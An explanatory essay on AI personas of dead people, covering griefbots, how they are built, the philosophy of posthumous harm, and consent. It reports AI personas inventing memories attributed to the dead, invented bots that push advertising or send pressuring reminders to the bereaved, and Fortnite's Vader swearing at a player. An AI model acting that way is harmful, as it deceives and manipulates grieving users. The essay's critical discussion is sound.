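# Norms for AI systems that speak as real people who have died

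## What does it mean for an AI to speak as a dead person?

An AI system speaks as a dead person when it answers questions or writes new text in the voice or under the name of a real person who has died. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and can continue almost any text in almost any style. The character that a developer or user tells the model to play is called its persona. Since about 2020, members of the public have been able to set up a persona of a dead person in an evening. Philosophers, lawyers and the bereaved disagree about who must give permission for such a persona, whether creating one can wrong the dead, and how talking to one affects people.

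### Three kinds of system

A griefbot simulates a dead person for people who knew them. Some writers call it a deadbot, a ghostbot or a generative ghost. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes how the engineer Eugenia Kuyda made a well-known griefbot after her best friend, Roman, died in an accident. She trained a neural network on the private text messages he had sent her because she wanted to preserve his memory.

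A historical-figure chatbot answers the public as someone known from the historical record, usually to teach or entertain. The Musée d'Orsay in Paris hired a start-up to make one of Vincent van Gogh from his writings. Scholars can consult those writings too, but no visitor ever met van Gogh, so none can notice from memory, as Kuyda could with Roman, that he would never have put something that way.

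Literary pastiche is new writing in an author's recognisable style, and it may or may not be presented as the author's own voice. The musician Laurie Anderson worked with the Australian Institute for Machine Learning on a system that writes new lyrics in the style of her late partner, Lou Reed. Pastiche depends mostly on the author's works, and its audience is readers or listeners who want another song or story.

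These categories overlap. The Reed system also converses, so it is a griefbot when Anderson chats with it. The Roman chatbot became available on social media and in app stores, where strangers could talk to it, and Roman's friends and family had mixed reactions.

### How a persona is built

A company first trains a general model, with no particular person in mind. *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), Jason Fagone's San Francisco Chronicle story about an early griefbot, explains that the model goes through books and web pages, measures how probable one word is after another, and later uses those probabilities to continue whatever a user types. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind that griefbot, learned from about half a trillion words. Such training text may well include a famous author's books, but it almost certainly doesn't include a private person's text messages, so somebody has to supply them.

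The data donor is the person whose messages, recordings or writings are used in the simulation. Some donors supply this material themselves. DeepBrain AI's Re;memory, for example, begins with seven hours of filming and interviews. More often, a relative gathers what is left and chooses what to include. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. One had written a timeline of how she and her boyfriend fell in love, and another entered a friend's pet phrases. A third gave the system her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything the family would have found shameful.

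The instruction, or prompt, comes next. It is text that the model reads before the conversation starts and continues in a consistent way. It can be very short. Project December, the service in Fagone's story, asked for a sample of what the bot might say and a paragraph describing the roles. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, pasted in a few old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and spent an hour on the paragraph. It included her dates of birth and death, her superstitions and her love for him, and described the conversation as one between Joshua and her ghost.

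The prompt also determines whether the system speaks as the dead person or about them, and nothing else about the model has to change. For a user study in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a short description of each participant's relative and varied the instruction. In first-person mode, the system speaks as the dead person ("I miss you"). In third-person mode, it speaks about them and might mention that Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip.

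A retrieval system searches the donor's stored documents for passages relevant to the question, then either reproduces them word for word or gives them to the model as material for an answer. Fredbot, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father Fred, replies only with exact quotations from letters and other papers that Fred left.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues training an existing language model on the donor's own words. This changes the model itself, so the donor's manner no longer depends on a description in the prompt. Fine-tuning works better with a lot of text, which most people don't leave, and it tends to teach a way of talking more reliably than it teaches facts.

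The last component is an optional voice or face. A separate model learns the sound of a voice from recordings and can then read out any text in it; similar methods animate a likeness. (Some statutes call the product a digital replica.) Two of Li and Lan's interviewees cloned a voice this way, and the work was slow and fiddly. A clone makes the words more convincing, but they are still no more the donor's than they were as text. Arab News' *Grieving South Koreans seek comfort in AI videos of deceased loved ones* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, Lee Geon Hui paid the Seoul company Vaice for a video of his late grandfather as a gift to his father. In a message Lee had written, the grandfather's likeness apologised for having opposed his son's decision to become a hairstylist.

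### A grandfather in forty messages

A user may ask about something the donor never wrote down. Suppose a granddaughter has forty text messages from her grandfather, perhaps 600 words in all. He calls her "pet", reports on his tomatoes, complains about the bus, mentions his wife Jean and signs off "Mind how you go". She pastes the messages into an ordinary chatbot, tells it to answer as him, and asks how he met her grandmother. The messages contain nothing about it.

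A typical reply would be: "Well, pet, it was a dance at the church hall. Chucking it down, and me in my brother's shoes. Jean laughed at them all night. Best thing I ever did, asking her. Mind how you go."

| Part of the reply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Pet", "Mind how you go", Jean's name | His messages, copied |
| Short sentences with words missing | His messages, imitated |
| "Chucking it down" as a turn of phrase | General training: an idiom that suits the dialect of the messages, though he never used it in them |
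| The dance, the hall, the rain, the shoes, the laughing | General training: stock details from stories about how couples of his generation met |
| "Best thing I ever did" | General training: a verdict on his marriage that he never gave in writing |

The last two rows are fabrication, meaning statements or memories that the system invents and attributes to the dead person. Some could be true by luck, since many couples did meet at dances, but nothing in the reply distinguishes the lucky guesses from the rest. The 600 words are in the model's input, so they strongly influence its wording, but they can't help with facts they don't contain.

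Fine-tuning on the forty messages would make the system sound more like him, but it wouldn't remove the invented church hall. Retrieval would search the messages and find nothing, so the reply would depend on how the designer handles an empty result. A quotation-only system like Fredbot would have nothing to quote. A generative system will produce an answer unless its instructions tell it to admit ignorance, and even that is awkward in the first person, because "I can't remember, pet" falsely claims that the man forgot something he surely remembered. A system speaking in the third person can truthfully say that his messages don't mention it, but it can invent a church hall just as easily.

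Li and Lan's interviews include a real case of this. A 29-year-old woman showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that the day had been very windy, and that the girl had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls the underlying problem "boundary conflation". SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains that accurate and invented answers arrive through the same interface, in the same style, from the same apparent speaker. On that account, the grandfather's use of "pet" is itself somewhat harmful, because a phrase the granddaughter recognises makes her more likely to believe what he says about the shoes.

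### Seven design choices

The grandfather is one of many possible designs. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder describe seven ways such systems can vary. Their term, generative ghost, covers only systems that can produce new content, which excludes Fredbot. It is otherwise broader than griefbot, because a generative ghost may also act in the world, for instance by earning money for the dead person's descendants, and need not have anything to do with grief.

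Provenance covers who made the system and whether the person it represents authorised it. A first-party ghost is made by the person it represents, and a third-party ghost by anyone else, such as a relative, an employer, an estate or a stranger. The dead person may have authorised a third-party ghost, for example in a will. The granddaughter's bot and most chatbots of historical figures are third-party and, as far as anyone knows, unauthorised.

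Deployment timeline refers to whether the system first ran before or after the person died. Morris and Brubaker expect many ghosts to begin as assistants that answer a living person's email in that person's style, and to become ghosts when their owner dies. The timing matters because a living owner can correct the system, though they may forget to say what should happen to it after their death.

The third dimension is whether the system speaks in the first or third person, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation and representation. This choice also covers whether the system uses the present tense about its subject, whether it has the person's name or a label like Fredbot, and whether it may claim to be alive or have a soul. Users don't always follow the designer's choice. Several people in the study by Manning and colleagues addressed the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa."

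Multiplicity is whether a dead person has one ghost or several. A person might want one version for a spouse and another for colleagues, with different limits on what each may reveal. Several can also appear by accident, for example if the granddaughter and her cousin each build a ghost of their grandfather and the two give different accounts of where he met Jean.

When setting the cutoff date, the designer decides whether the persona stays as it was at death or keeps changing. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a parent who has lost a child. A static simulation would always talk like a small child, while an evolving one might grow up and become less like anyone who existed with each year. The designer can also update the persona's information about the world or leave it fixed, which affects whether a simulated grandfather can say who won the last election or that his granddaughter has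 married.

An AI that speaks as a dead person can take forms ranging from text on a screen to a mixed-reality avatar or a robot. Such systems could also represent animals, since people may want AI ghosts of their pets.

Morris and Brubaker based the scheme on press reports, company descriptions and their own expertise, and they expect later studies to revise it. It doesn't cover the issue raised by the forty messages, because none of its seven dimensions measures how much of what the system says is based on the donor's own words. Two systems with identical settings on all seven could differ enormously in this respect. Morris and Brubaker discuss false information separately, as a risk to the dead person's reputation.

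### Whose claims can conflict

At least six parties have a stake in the simulation, and one person can be more than one of them. The dead person, or data donor, had wishes about their privacy and reputation. The user, meaning anyone who converses with the simulation, wants comfort, information or a good lyric. The rest of the family may not want the simulation at all. The rights holder is the heir, executor or company that legally controls uses of the dead person's name, voice or likeness. The other two parties are the company that runs the service and the public.

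In the grandfather's case, the granddaughter is the user. Her father may have inherited whatever rights exist, and may hate the idea. Jean, if she is alive, knows that it wasn't a church hall. Barbeau seems to have taken claims like these seriously. He got permission from Jessica's relatives before he would talk to a reporter about her, according to Fagone's comments in *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated reprint of the Chronicle story.

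Companies have their own interest in keeping people talking and paying. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes a scenario in which a firm builds a man's avatar from scraped or purchased data, without anyone asking, and then offers his family the chance to talk to it for $9.99 a month. The public's interest is clearest where witnesses to history are dying. In Worth's *generative ghosts have landlords*, Brubaker reports that Holocaust museums are asking whether they can build generative ghosts of the last survivors in time. Such a museum wants the ghost to be accurate for future generations, and a survivor's children may or may not want that for their mother.

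### From Project December to 2026

Attempts to simulate dead people predate the current models. In 2013 a service called LivesOn, now defunct, promised to keep posting to Twitter in a dead user's style. The individual projects that followed took considerable skill. Kuyda built a chatbot of Roman. The data scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad made a bot from his father's data so that his children could talk to their grandfather, and James Vlahos made a "Dadbot" from his father's voice notes, messages and pictures.

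Project December removed the need for skill. Jason Rohrer, a video game designer, released it in the summer of 2020 using a borrowed GPT-3 login, and an account cost $5. Rohrer was paying for computing time, so each bot ran on a fixed number of credits. When they ran out, the chat ended and the bot's memory of it disappeared. Rohrer hadn't designed the site for mourning, but Barbeau noticed that no rule stopped him from simulating a real person. His first conversation with the Jessica bot lasted ten hours.

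Vlahos turned his Dadbot into a company, HereAfter AI, which took a much more cautious approach. Customers recorded their own stories by answering questions from an interviewing program, and after they died their families could ask questions and hear the matching recordings. In December 2021, the legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa pointed out in JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law* that HereAfter differed from earlier ghostbots because it was based on an agreement the person signed while alive.

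Despite its caution, HereAfter announced in July 2026 that it was closing and told customers to email for their recordings, according to 小金牙 (2026), in *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意*, a Chinese article whose title means roughly that reviving relatives with AI doesn't look like a good business. Some customers had paid $199.99 for a one-off package. StoryFile, which sells interactive video of people answering questions, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024, though it still operates. Eternos, another such company, renamed itself Uare.ai, raised $10.3 million and began seeking living clients who want to sell their expertise through an AI double. These businesses may struggle partly because customers can stop paying for a griefbot once it has helped them. One user 小金牙 describes was already less inclined to renew because he felt he could slowly let go.

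Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reports a growing market, and CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes start-ups in July 2026 building simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings. The market can grow even as specialist firms open and close, and much of the activity happens outside companies that sell grief services. Of the 26 people whom Li and Lan interviewed, 17 had used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, to simulate a parent, a grandparent, a brother or a teacher. A Doubao user only has to remember the person and type, whereas HereAfter needed the dead person's signature before it could begin.

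## Can a dead person be wronged by words put in their mouth?

HereAfter's customers had agreed to a simulation. Most people whom griefbots imitate never did, and van Gogh could not have known there was anything to agree to. The lack of consent might understandably matter to relatives. The question of whether it can matter to the dead themselves is much older than griefbots, and philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to wills, corpses and reputations.

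A posthumous interest is a stake that a person had while alive in how things go after their death. If defeating that interest makes the person's life go worse, it does them posthumous harm. Wronging someone is different from harming them, because it means failing in a duty towards them. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, points out that a thief might benefit his victim and still wrong him.

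### The Epicurean argument

The case against posthumous harm goes back to a Greek philosopher who taught in Athens around 300 BC and wanted to cure his students of the fear of death. "Good and evil imply awareness," wrote Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, "and death is the privation of all awareness." The letter is about death itself and doesn't discuss what the living do afterwards, but later writers have extended its reasoning to posthumous events. One version concerns experience:

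1. Nothing is bad for a person unless they are aware of it.
2. The dead are aware of nothing.
3. While alive, nobody is aware of an event that happens after their death.
4. So nothing that happens after a person's death is bad for them.

Another version concerns existence, and starts from the remark that "when death is come, we are not":

1. A person must exist at the time when a harm befalls them.
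2. A harm befalls a person when the harmful event happens, or later.
3. After death, the person no longer exists.
4. So nothing that happens after a person's death harms them.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who thinks a griefbot can harm the person it imitates has to reject a premise. Religious believers often deny that the dead have stopped existing. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, also mentions African traditions in which ancestors remain persons for as long as the living remember them. The philosophers below assume that death is the end, so they have to explain who suffers the harm and when.

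### Harm that nobody feels

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that things people never become aware of can still be bad for them. In his view, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. It is also bad for an author if, after his death, everyone comes to believe that his brother wrote his books. Nagel thinks people suffer when they discover a betrayal because the betrayal was already bad for them.

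Nagel imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. He doesn't mind his condition, but most people would call it a catastrophe for him, and they would pity the adult he used to be. Nagel concludes that some misfortunes are relations between a person and circumstances outside the boundaries of their life. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise is "an injury to the dead man".

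He is much less definite about timing. He says a misfortune may have no location in time, even though a person does. He thinks this shouldn't trouble us, but it has troubled many philosophers since.

George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) argues that an event after someone's death can harm the living person they were, whom Pitcher calls the ante-mortem person. He concedes that the dead are now "so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*) and that nobody can harm dust. But on his account, an event harms people when it is contrary to one of their more important desires or interests, and people have important desires about what will happen after they die. The harm belongs to the time when they were alive and had those desires.

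Pitcher denies that this means a later event alters an earlier life. His example is the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose that William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. Then throughout the boy's life, Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it. He would have had the same misfortune if he had died first. William's later death would have made this true of his father's past without causing anything in it. Similarly, if the world ended during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, that would make it true that Reagan was the penultimate president even while he was in office.

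In 1977 the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest and held that some interests survive their owner. Critics objected that an interest can't exist without somebody whose interest it is, and in *Harm to Others* (1984) he adopted Pitcher's view instead. Taylor's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) rejects that view but presents Feinberg's cases fairly. A woman gives thirty years to one great undertaking. In Case A it collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the news so that she dies contented. In Case B it collapses a year after her death. She never learns of the collapse in either case, and the same interests suffer to the same extent, so Feinberg thinks that anyone who sees a harm in Case A must see one in Case B. In Case C conspirators cause the collapse after her death, and they also break solemn promises to her,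 reveal her secrets and spread lies about her. Feinberg thinks they have plainly wronged someone, and asks who it could be if not her.

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) turns these intuitions into an explicit argument, which Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, reproduces. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. One person's act can inflict unfelt harm on another.
2. If it can, then frustrating someone's desire harms them.
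3. If frustrating someone's desire harms them, then an act can harm a person who is already dead.
4. So an act can harm a person who is already dead.

To show that people can be harmed without feeling it, Boonin describes a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be monogamous. Carol has an affair that Bob never discovers and that never affects his experience. Boonin compares Bob with Rob, whose life is identical except that his partner is faithful, and expects most readers to think that Rob's life goes better. He argues that the best explanation is that Bob's life isn't going the way Bob wants. He later limits the principle to desires about matters relevant to the person's own life, since it would be odd if a stranger's death could make someone's life go worse because of a passing wish about the stranger's health.

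Boonin's reply on timing resembles Pitcher's, though he rejects the details of Pitcher's and Feinberg's account. A future event can make a present belief false without causing anything in the present. If a woman believes on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and Saturday is dry, her belief was already false on Monday. A future event can frustrate a present desire in the same way. Boonin adds that Carol's affair harms Bob immediately even if he is far away, although no physical cause could reach him instantly. If that limit doesn't rule out harm to Bob, the impossibility of backward causation doesn't rule out harm to the dead.

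### The sceptics

Ernest Partridge objected in 1981 that "nothing happens to the dead," as quoted in *The interests of the dead*. He argues that having an interest in something means standing to gain or lose by it, and that nothing survivors do can change the moments a completed life contains. He accepts Feinberg's comparison between slandering the dead and slandering a living man who never hears of it or feels any effect, but unlike Feinberg, he concludes that neither slander does any harm. He admits that this looks absurd, and suggests that readers resist it because they never quite believe the slander will have no effects. Joan Callahan likewise argued in 1987 that a person's interests end at death.

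Taylor concentrates on the Reagan example. He calls being the penultimate president a sequential property, one that a man has merely because of his place in a series, so later events can determine whether he has it. But an event harms someone only if it leaves their well-being lower than it was before, or than it would otherwise have been. The example therefore doesn't show that later events can determine how well a man lived.

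Hauskeller has two other objections. He argues that if it is already true that a woman's book will burn after her death, then the future is fixed, and if the future is still open, then nothing has yet harmed her. Timmerman reports that Boonin addresses this objection and shows that his own argument works on any of the usual views about time and truth. Hauskeller also objects that no life would ever be finished. Suppose someone destroys a philosopher's masterpiece just after his death, a copy turns up 200 years later, and in another thousand years everyone has forgotten it. His life would seem to have been wasted, then good, then wasted again. A defender can answer that the value of the life never changed and that people were only finding out what it was. That is consistent, but it means that nobody can know how well anyone's life went until history is over.

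Taylor's objection seems the most serious, but it relies on his hedonism, the view that a person's well-being depends only on the pleasures and pains they experience. Olick (2013), in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, a review of Taylor's book, remarks that this view makes posthumous harm impossible "seemingly by definition". Someone who thinks a life goes better when it goes as the person wanted can accept Taylor's exact definition of harm and still say that an event after death left the life worse than it would otherwise have been. The argument about time therefore matters less than it first appears to. Most of the disagreement is about whether Bob's life is worse than Rob's, and Timmerman thinks Boonin's argument will persuade only people who already believe it is.

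### Wrongs without harm

Even if the sceptics are right that the dead cannot be wronged, it might still be wrong to put words in a dead person's mouth, and there are several ways to explain why.

One view is that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Hauskeller, who rejects posthumous harm, compares harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging someone to remembering them, which doesn't. Chan makes a similar point about promises. Many people think breaking a promise is wrong whether or not it harms anyone, so they will condemn a broken deathbed promise even if they reject Boonin's premises. Taylor goes further than most sceptics and also denies that the dead can be wronged. According to Olick, he holds that the dead have no rights to violate. Taylor says that when a dead woman's project fails, this is a harm *for* her, because it thwarts something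 she valued, but not a harm *to* her, because it doesn't affect her well-being. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two.

A second explanation is that only survivors are wronged. A persona that insults a dead man's widow, or tells his children that he never loved them, hurts living people, and we can see why that is wrong without any metaphysics. But on this view, how a dead person may be treated depends entirely on who is left and how they feel. Someone who died without family, or whose family would enjoy the insults, has no protection.

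Partridge's own explanation is broader. He asks what would have followed if Alfred Nobel's relatives had overturned his will and spent the prize money on hospitals. Nobel's life would have been no different, but if people routinely overturned wills, nobody could count on their own, and Nobel would have had little reason to write his. People honor the wishes of the dead partly because they want to be able to make plans that outlast them. The same reasoning applies to speech, since someone who expects strangers to make her say anything they like after her death may leave fewer letters and recordings, or none. The argument is strongest against a general practice that people know about, and gives very little reason to object to one private chatbot that nobody ever hears of.

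In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, then both at Oxford, treat the data a person leaves online as an "informational body", comparable to a corpse. Companies that sell simulations have a financial incentive to alter this body to keep customers paying, and Öhman and Floridi hold that doing so violates human dignity. A year later, in *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry*, they proposed borrowing from the rules museums follow when exhibiting human remains. This view doesn't require the dead to have interests, any more than the rule against selling a skeleton as a novelty does. Its weakness is that a persona may use none of the data the person left. Many of the Doubao users whom Li and Lan interviewed described a relative from memory, and the model invented the rest.

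### Speaking as someone and speaking about them

Of these philosophers, only Öhman and Floridi were writing about machines that speak as the dead. The nearest case in the classic texts is Nagel's example of an author whose books everybody credits to his brother. An AI persona does the opposite by crediting a dead person with words they didn't write.

Most discussion of lies about the dead concerns defamation. Don Herzog's *Defaming the Dead* uses case law, art and literature to attack the "oblivion thesis", the view that nothing after our deaths can affect us, according to Williams's (2018) review. Defamation requires a false statement that damages a reputation, but a griefbot's inventions are usually flattering. It may make a cold father sound warm, which is false but improves his reputation.

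A biography can be just as false, but a biographer makes claims in his own name and readers can ask for his evidence. In Lee Geon Hui's video, a likeness of his grandfather apologises to Lee's father for opposing his career. If Lee had instead told his father that the grandfather probably regretted it, his father could have considered whether that was likely. Apologising, forgiving, promising, confessing and endorsing can be done only by the person concerned or someone they have authorised. An invented apology is therefore more than a mistaken report of the grandfather's feelings, because it presents him as having done something he never did.

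Historical novelists invent first-person speech too. Robert Graves wrote *I, Claudius* as the memoir of a Roman emperor, and hardly anyone thinks he wronged Claudius. Graves's name is on the cover, and readers know they are reading a novel. Satire also depends on the audience realising that its target never said the words. Griefbot users know they are talking to a machine, but this helps them less than the cover of a novel would, because they have good reason to think that some of the replies come from real messages. The woman whose AI grandmother described a memory of a scarf on a windy day knew that it was an AI, but she still couldn't tell whether the scarf was real.

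A forged letter is a better comparison. It borrows the authority of a person's own word, and it seems objectionable even when nothing in it would harm the person's reputation. But a forger chooses the false sentence and means to deceive, whereas often nobody chose what a language model says, so it is harder to decide who did wrong. A forged letter is also a single document that a historian can expose, while a persona makes new statements in every conversation, most of which only one person will ever see.

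Feinberg's method can help show whether this wrongs the dead person or only the people who believe the words. Suppose a chatbot speaks as a living woman without her permission and tells her friends that she forgives her brother. She is abroad and never finds out. Most people would say that she has a complaint separate from any her friends have. If so, it is hard to see why she would lose that complaint if she had died the week before. Partridge could deny that the chatbot harms her in either case, but he would then need another explanation of why it is objectionable. The seriousness of the wrong must depend on the words. Inventing a church hall where a grandfather met his wife is trivial unless he cared a great deal about the story, but having him forgive someone is a more serious matter.

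### Three cases

Here are three hypothetical personas. A grandmother told her family that her first marriage was nobody's business. After her death, her grandson pastes her messages into a chatbot and asks about the marriage, and the chatbot generates a tender, made-up story. A woman campaigned against a dam for thirty years, and after her death the construction company releases a video in which she endorses it. A museum's chatbot of Epicurus, who died more than two thousand years ago, tells visitors that he lay awake terrified of dying.

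| Why it might be wrong | Grandmother | Campaigner | Epicurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated desires (Pitcher, Boonin) | Harm, if she wanted people to leave the subject alone | Serious harm | Harm, if he wanted people to know what he believed |
| A broken promise | Only if somebody promised her | Only if somebody promised her | No |
| Duties to survivors | Depends on the family | Yes, to relatives and fellow campaigners | No |
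| Assurance for the living | Slight, unless the practice is common | Strong | Almost none |
| Dignity of digital remains | Yes, because he used her messages | Yes, if the company used her recordings | Doubtful: he wrote for readers |
| False first-person speech | Yes | Yes | Yes, though visitors can check his letter |

Taylor would say that none of the three has been wronged, though he could still object to the effects on the living. Nearly everyone else condemns the company, but they would disagree again if an environmental group made the video instead and had the campaigner endorse a cause she would have supported. Boonin allows for posthumous benefits, so on his theory the video might even be good for her. But people often decline to lend their names to causes they agree with, and she never had the chance to decline, so the objection to false first-person speech still applies.

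Epicurus's own argument implies that the museum cannot harm him. Yet he seems to have cared at least somewhat about the future, since his will, preserved by the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, provided for an annual celebration of his birthday. For Pitcher and Boonin, the two thousand years since his death make no difference, because the frustrated desire was that of a living man, and he is the one harmed. Any duties to his survivors expired long ago, and people drafting wills today don't worry about how museums treat him. Archaeologists already face the same problem with bones. Scarre, in *‘Sapient trouble-tombs’?*, asks how anything done to ancient remains could wrong a person who no longer exists, and argues that the question belongs with wider ones about how the living should treat the dead.

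Even if the long dead do have claims, someone has to weigh them against the interests of the living. Chan's example is the overflowing cemeteries of eighteenth-century Paris. The people buried there probably would not have wanted their bones moved to an ossuary that tourists visit, but the living clearly benefited from the move. Boonin suggests weighing such claims by the strength of the desires involved. Chan finds this insufficient to settle the hard cases, and it is especially difficult to apply to personas because few of the dead had any desire about being simulated. Boonin's argument is about frustrating desires that people actually had, so it isn't enough that the grandmother would have hated being simulated.

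Whether the bot has frustrated the grandmother's desire depends on exactly what she wanted. If she wanted people to leave the subject of her first marriage alone, it has. If she wanted nobody to find out about the marriage, it hasn't, because its story is invented and her grandson has learned nothing. A developer could make the bot less likely to invent a first husband by improving its access to her old messages, but if those messages mention the marriage, the bot would also become more likely to reveal it. It could quote her accurately, putting no false words in her mouth, and her grandson would still find out what she wanted to keep from him.

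## Whose consent is needed, and what can it cover?

The grandson could have avoided most of this trouble by asking his grandmother while she was alive. She could have told him whether she minded being simulated and which subjects to leave out. But she couldn't have consented for his mother, who might hate the idea, or for his sister, who might not want a chatbot to use her childhood nickname.

The data donor can consent only before death. Afterwards, the family or the rights holder can permit the use of whatever they control, such as a box of letters or the commercial use of a name. A widow who signs such a permission is deciding what to do with her husband's things. She may well be following his wishes, but her signature doesn't show what they were. The user separately decides whether to let a simulation of someone they knew talk to them.

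These decisions can differ even in a family that isn't quarrelling. After he was diagnosed with terminal cancer, Michael Bommer worked with the company Eternos on an interactive version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases for the voice and answered questions about his life and views. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites a German report that the simulation would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it. Bommer was enthusiastic, but his wife wasn't sure she would ever use it.

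### Mutual consent

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) proposes a principle of mutual consent, under which both the donor and the user should agree to take part. It distinguishes the user from the "data recipient", who holds the donor's messages after the donor's death and can hand them to a company. The data recipient may also be the user. To show what can go wrong, the paper describes three invented companies whose products were already technically possible and legal.

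Bianca, who is 35, uses a service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She uploads Laura's texts and voice messages. She can't afford the paid version at fifty euros a month, so she accepts the free one, which carries advertising. The bot imitates Laura very well, down to her typing errors. One evening, when Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order one from a delivery company instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother, and discovers that she can delete her own account but not the bot.

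Laura died before most people had heard of such services, so she never had a chance to consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska add that her consent would not have been enough. Even if Bianca was right that Laura would have liked an interactive portrait, a company that uses it to sell food still threatens Laura's dignity. They want providers to offer a respectful way to retire a bot, and to retire bots automatically after a long period without use.

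In the Paren't scenario, the donor consents about as fully as anyone could. Anna is dying, and she and her husband John want their eight-year-old son, Sam, to have a simulation of her. She uploads her messages and recordings, talks to the bot regularly and adjusts its stories. After the funeral, Sam refers to his mother in the past tense and the bot corrects him. Later it starts describing an in-person meeting with him. John thinks the app is working well and doesn't notice.

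Sam can't give meaningful consent, and his father has decided for him. Parents make many such decisions after a death, including whether a child goes to the funeral, so this alone doesn't show that John did wrong. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would still restrict these services to adults. They concede that very little research exists on children who grieve with chatbots, and they argue that nobody should experiment on a vulnerable group in the meantime. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska also worries that a family could use a bot to hide a parent's death from a child.

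The last company is Stay. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly buys a simulation of himself so his grandchildren can get to know him. A few days after his funeral, his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, each receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders, some written by the bot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting, but she feels guilty about stopping. When she asks Stay to deactivate the bot, the company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years and switching it off would break the contract.

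Under mutual consent, Stay would have needed explicit agreement from Rebecca and Simon before introducing them to the bot, and they could have stopped at any time. Someone would still have had to ask them, and that request ought to come from the company or a relative, in their own name, since Simon might want to refuse messages from the simulated Henry.

Mutual consent, despite its name, requires explicit agreement from users, while providers need only encourage donors to give it. Öhman and Floridi had proposed banning the re-creation of relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unfeasible, partly because a company would struggle to verify what a dead person had agreed to. They suggest prompting customers instead, with questions such as whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person would like to be remembered. *The Making of Digital Ghosts*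 wrongly credits them with a stricter, possibly better rule, under which nobody may build a bot without consent from the donor or at least the next of kin.

Verification is hard when a customer types a description of his mother into a general-purpose chatbot. It is much easier for a specialist company, which can have donors record the material themselves, as HereAfter did. Few companies seem to do this. Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 products, including pet memorials and voice-cloning tools. Fourteen emphasised recording or creation by the person represented, while 53 relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material. Of the 29 services specifically for simulating or preserving dead people, 27 published little or nothing usable about consent or authority. One person did most of the coding, and the study covered only public documents, so some of these companies may have better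 procedures that are visible only after logging in.

### James Earl Jones and the voice of Darth Vader

The actor James Earl Jones, who voiced Darth Vader in the Star Wars films, gave unusually clear consent. In 2022, when he was 91, he permitted Disney and Lucasfilm to re-create the voice with AI and archival recordings in future Star Wars projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *James Earl Jones has stepped back from voicing Darth Vader* (2022). The Ukrainian company Respeecher had already worked on the voice for the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, and Jones had guided the performance. According to a Vanity Fair account quoted by Geek'd Con, the sound team told him their plans for Vader and followed his advice.

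Jones died in September 2024. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a Vader that players could recruit and talk to in its video game Fortnite. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) names the models as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and an ElevenLabs speech model. It thanks Jones's estate and quotes his family, who said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the voice. Players had to press a button to speak to Vader, and The Walt Disney Company announced that those under 13 would need a parent's permission. So the donor, the estate and the users had all agreed.

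On the first day, Vader swore at a player in Jones's voice after the player had sworn. In another clip, the character appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic told Game File (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*) that it had pushed a fix immediately and that this shouldn't happen again.

Jones's consent was valid, but he could not have known what he was consenting to. He had guided work on a scripted series, where writers supply the lines and an actor can object to them. ChatGPT came out two months after the news of his agreement. Even a donor who fully understands language models can't read the replies in advance, because they don't exist yet. The A.V. Club's *Fortnite resurrects James Earl Jones' voice via AI* objects that the dead can't "continuously consent" to how others use their likeness. A living actor who heard that clip could have threatened to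 withdraw, but after Jones died, only other people could do so for him.

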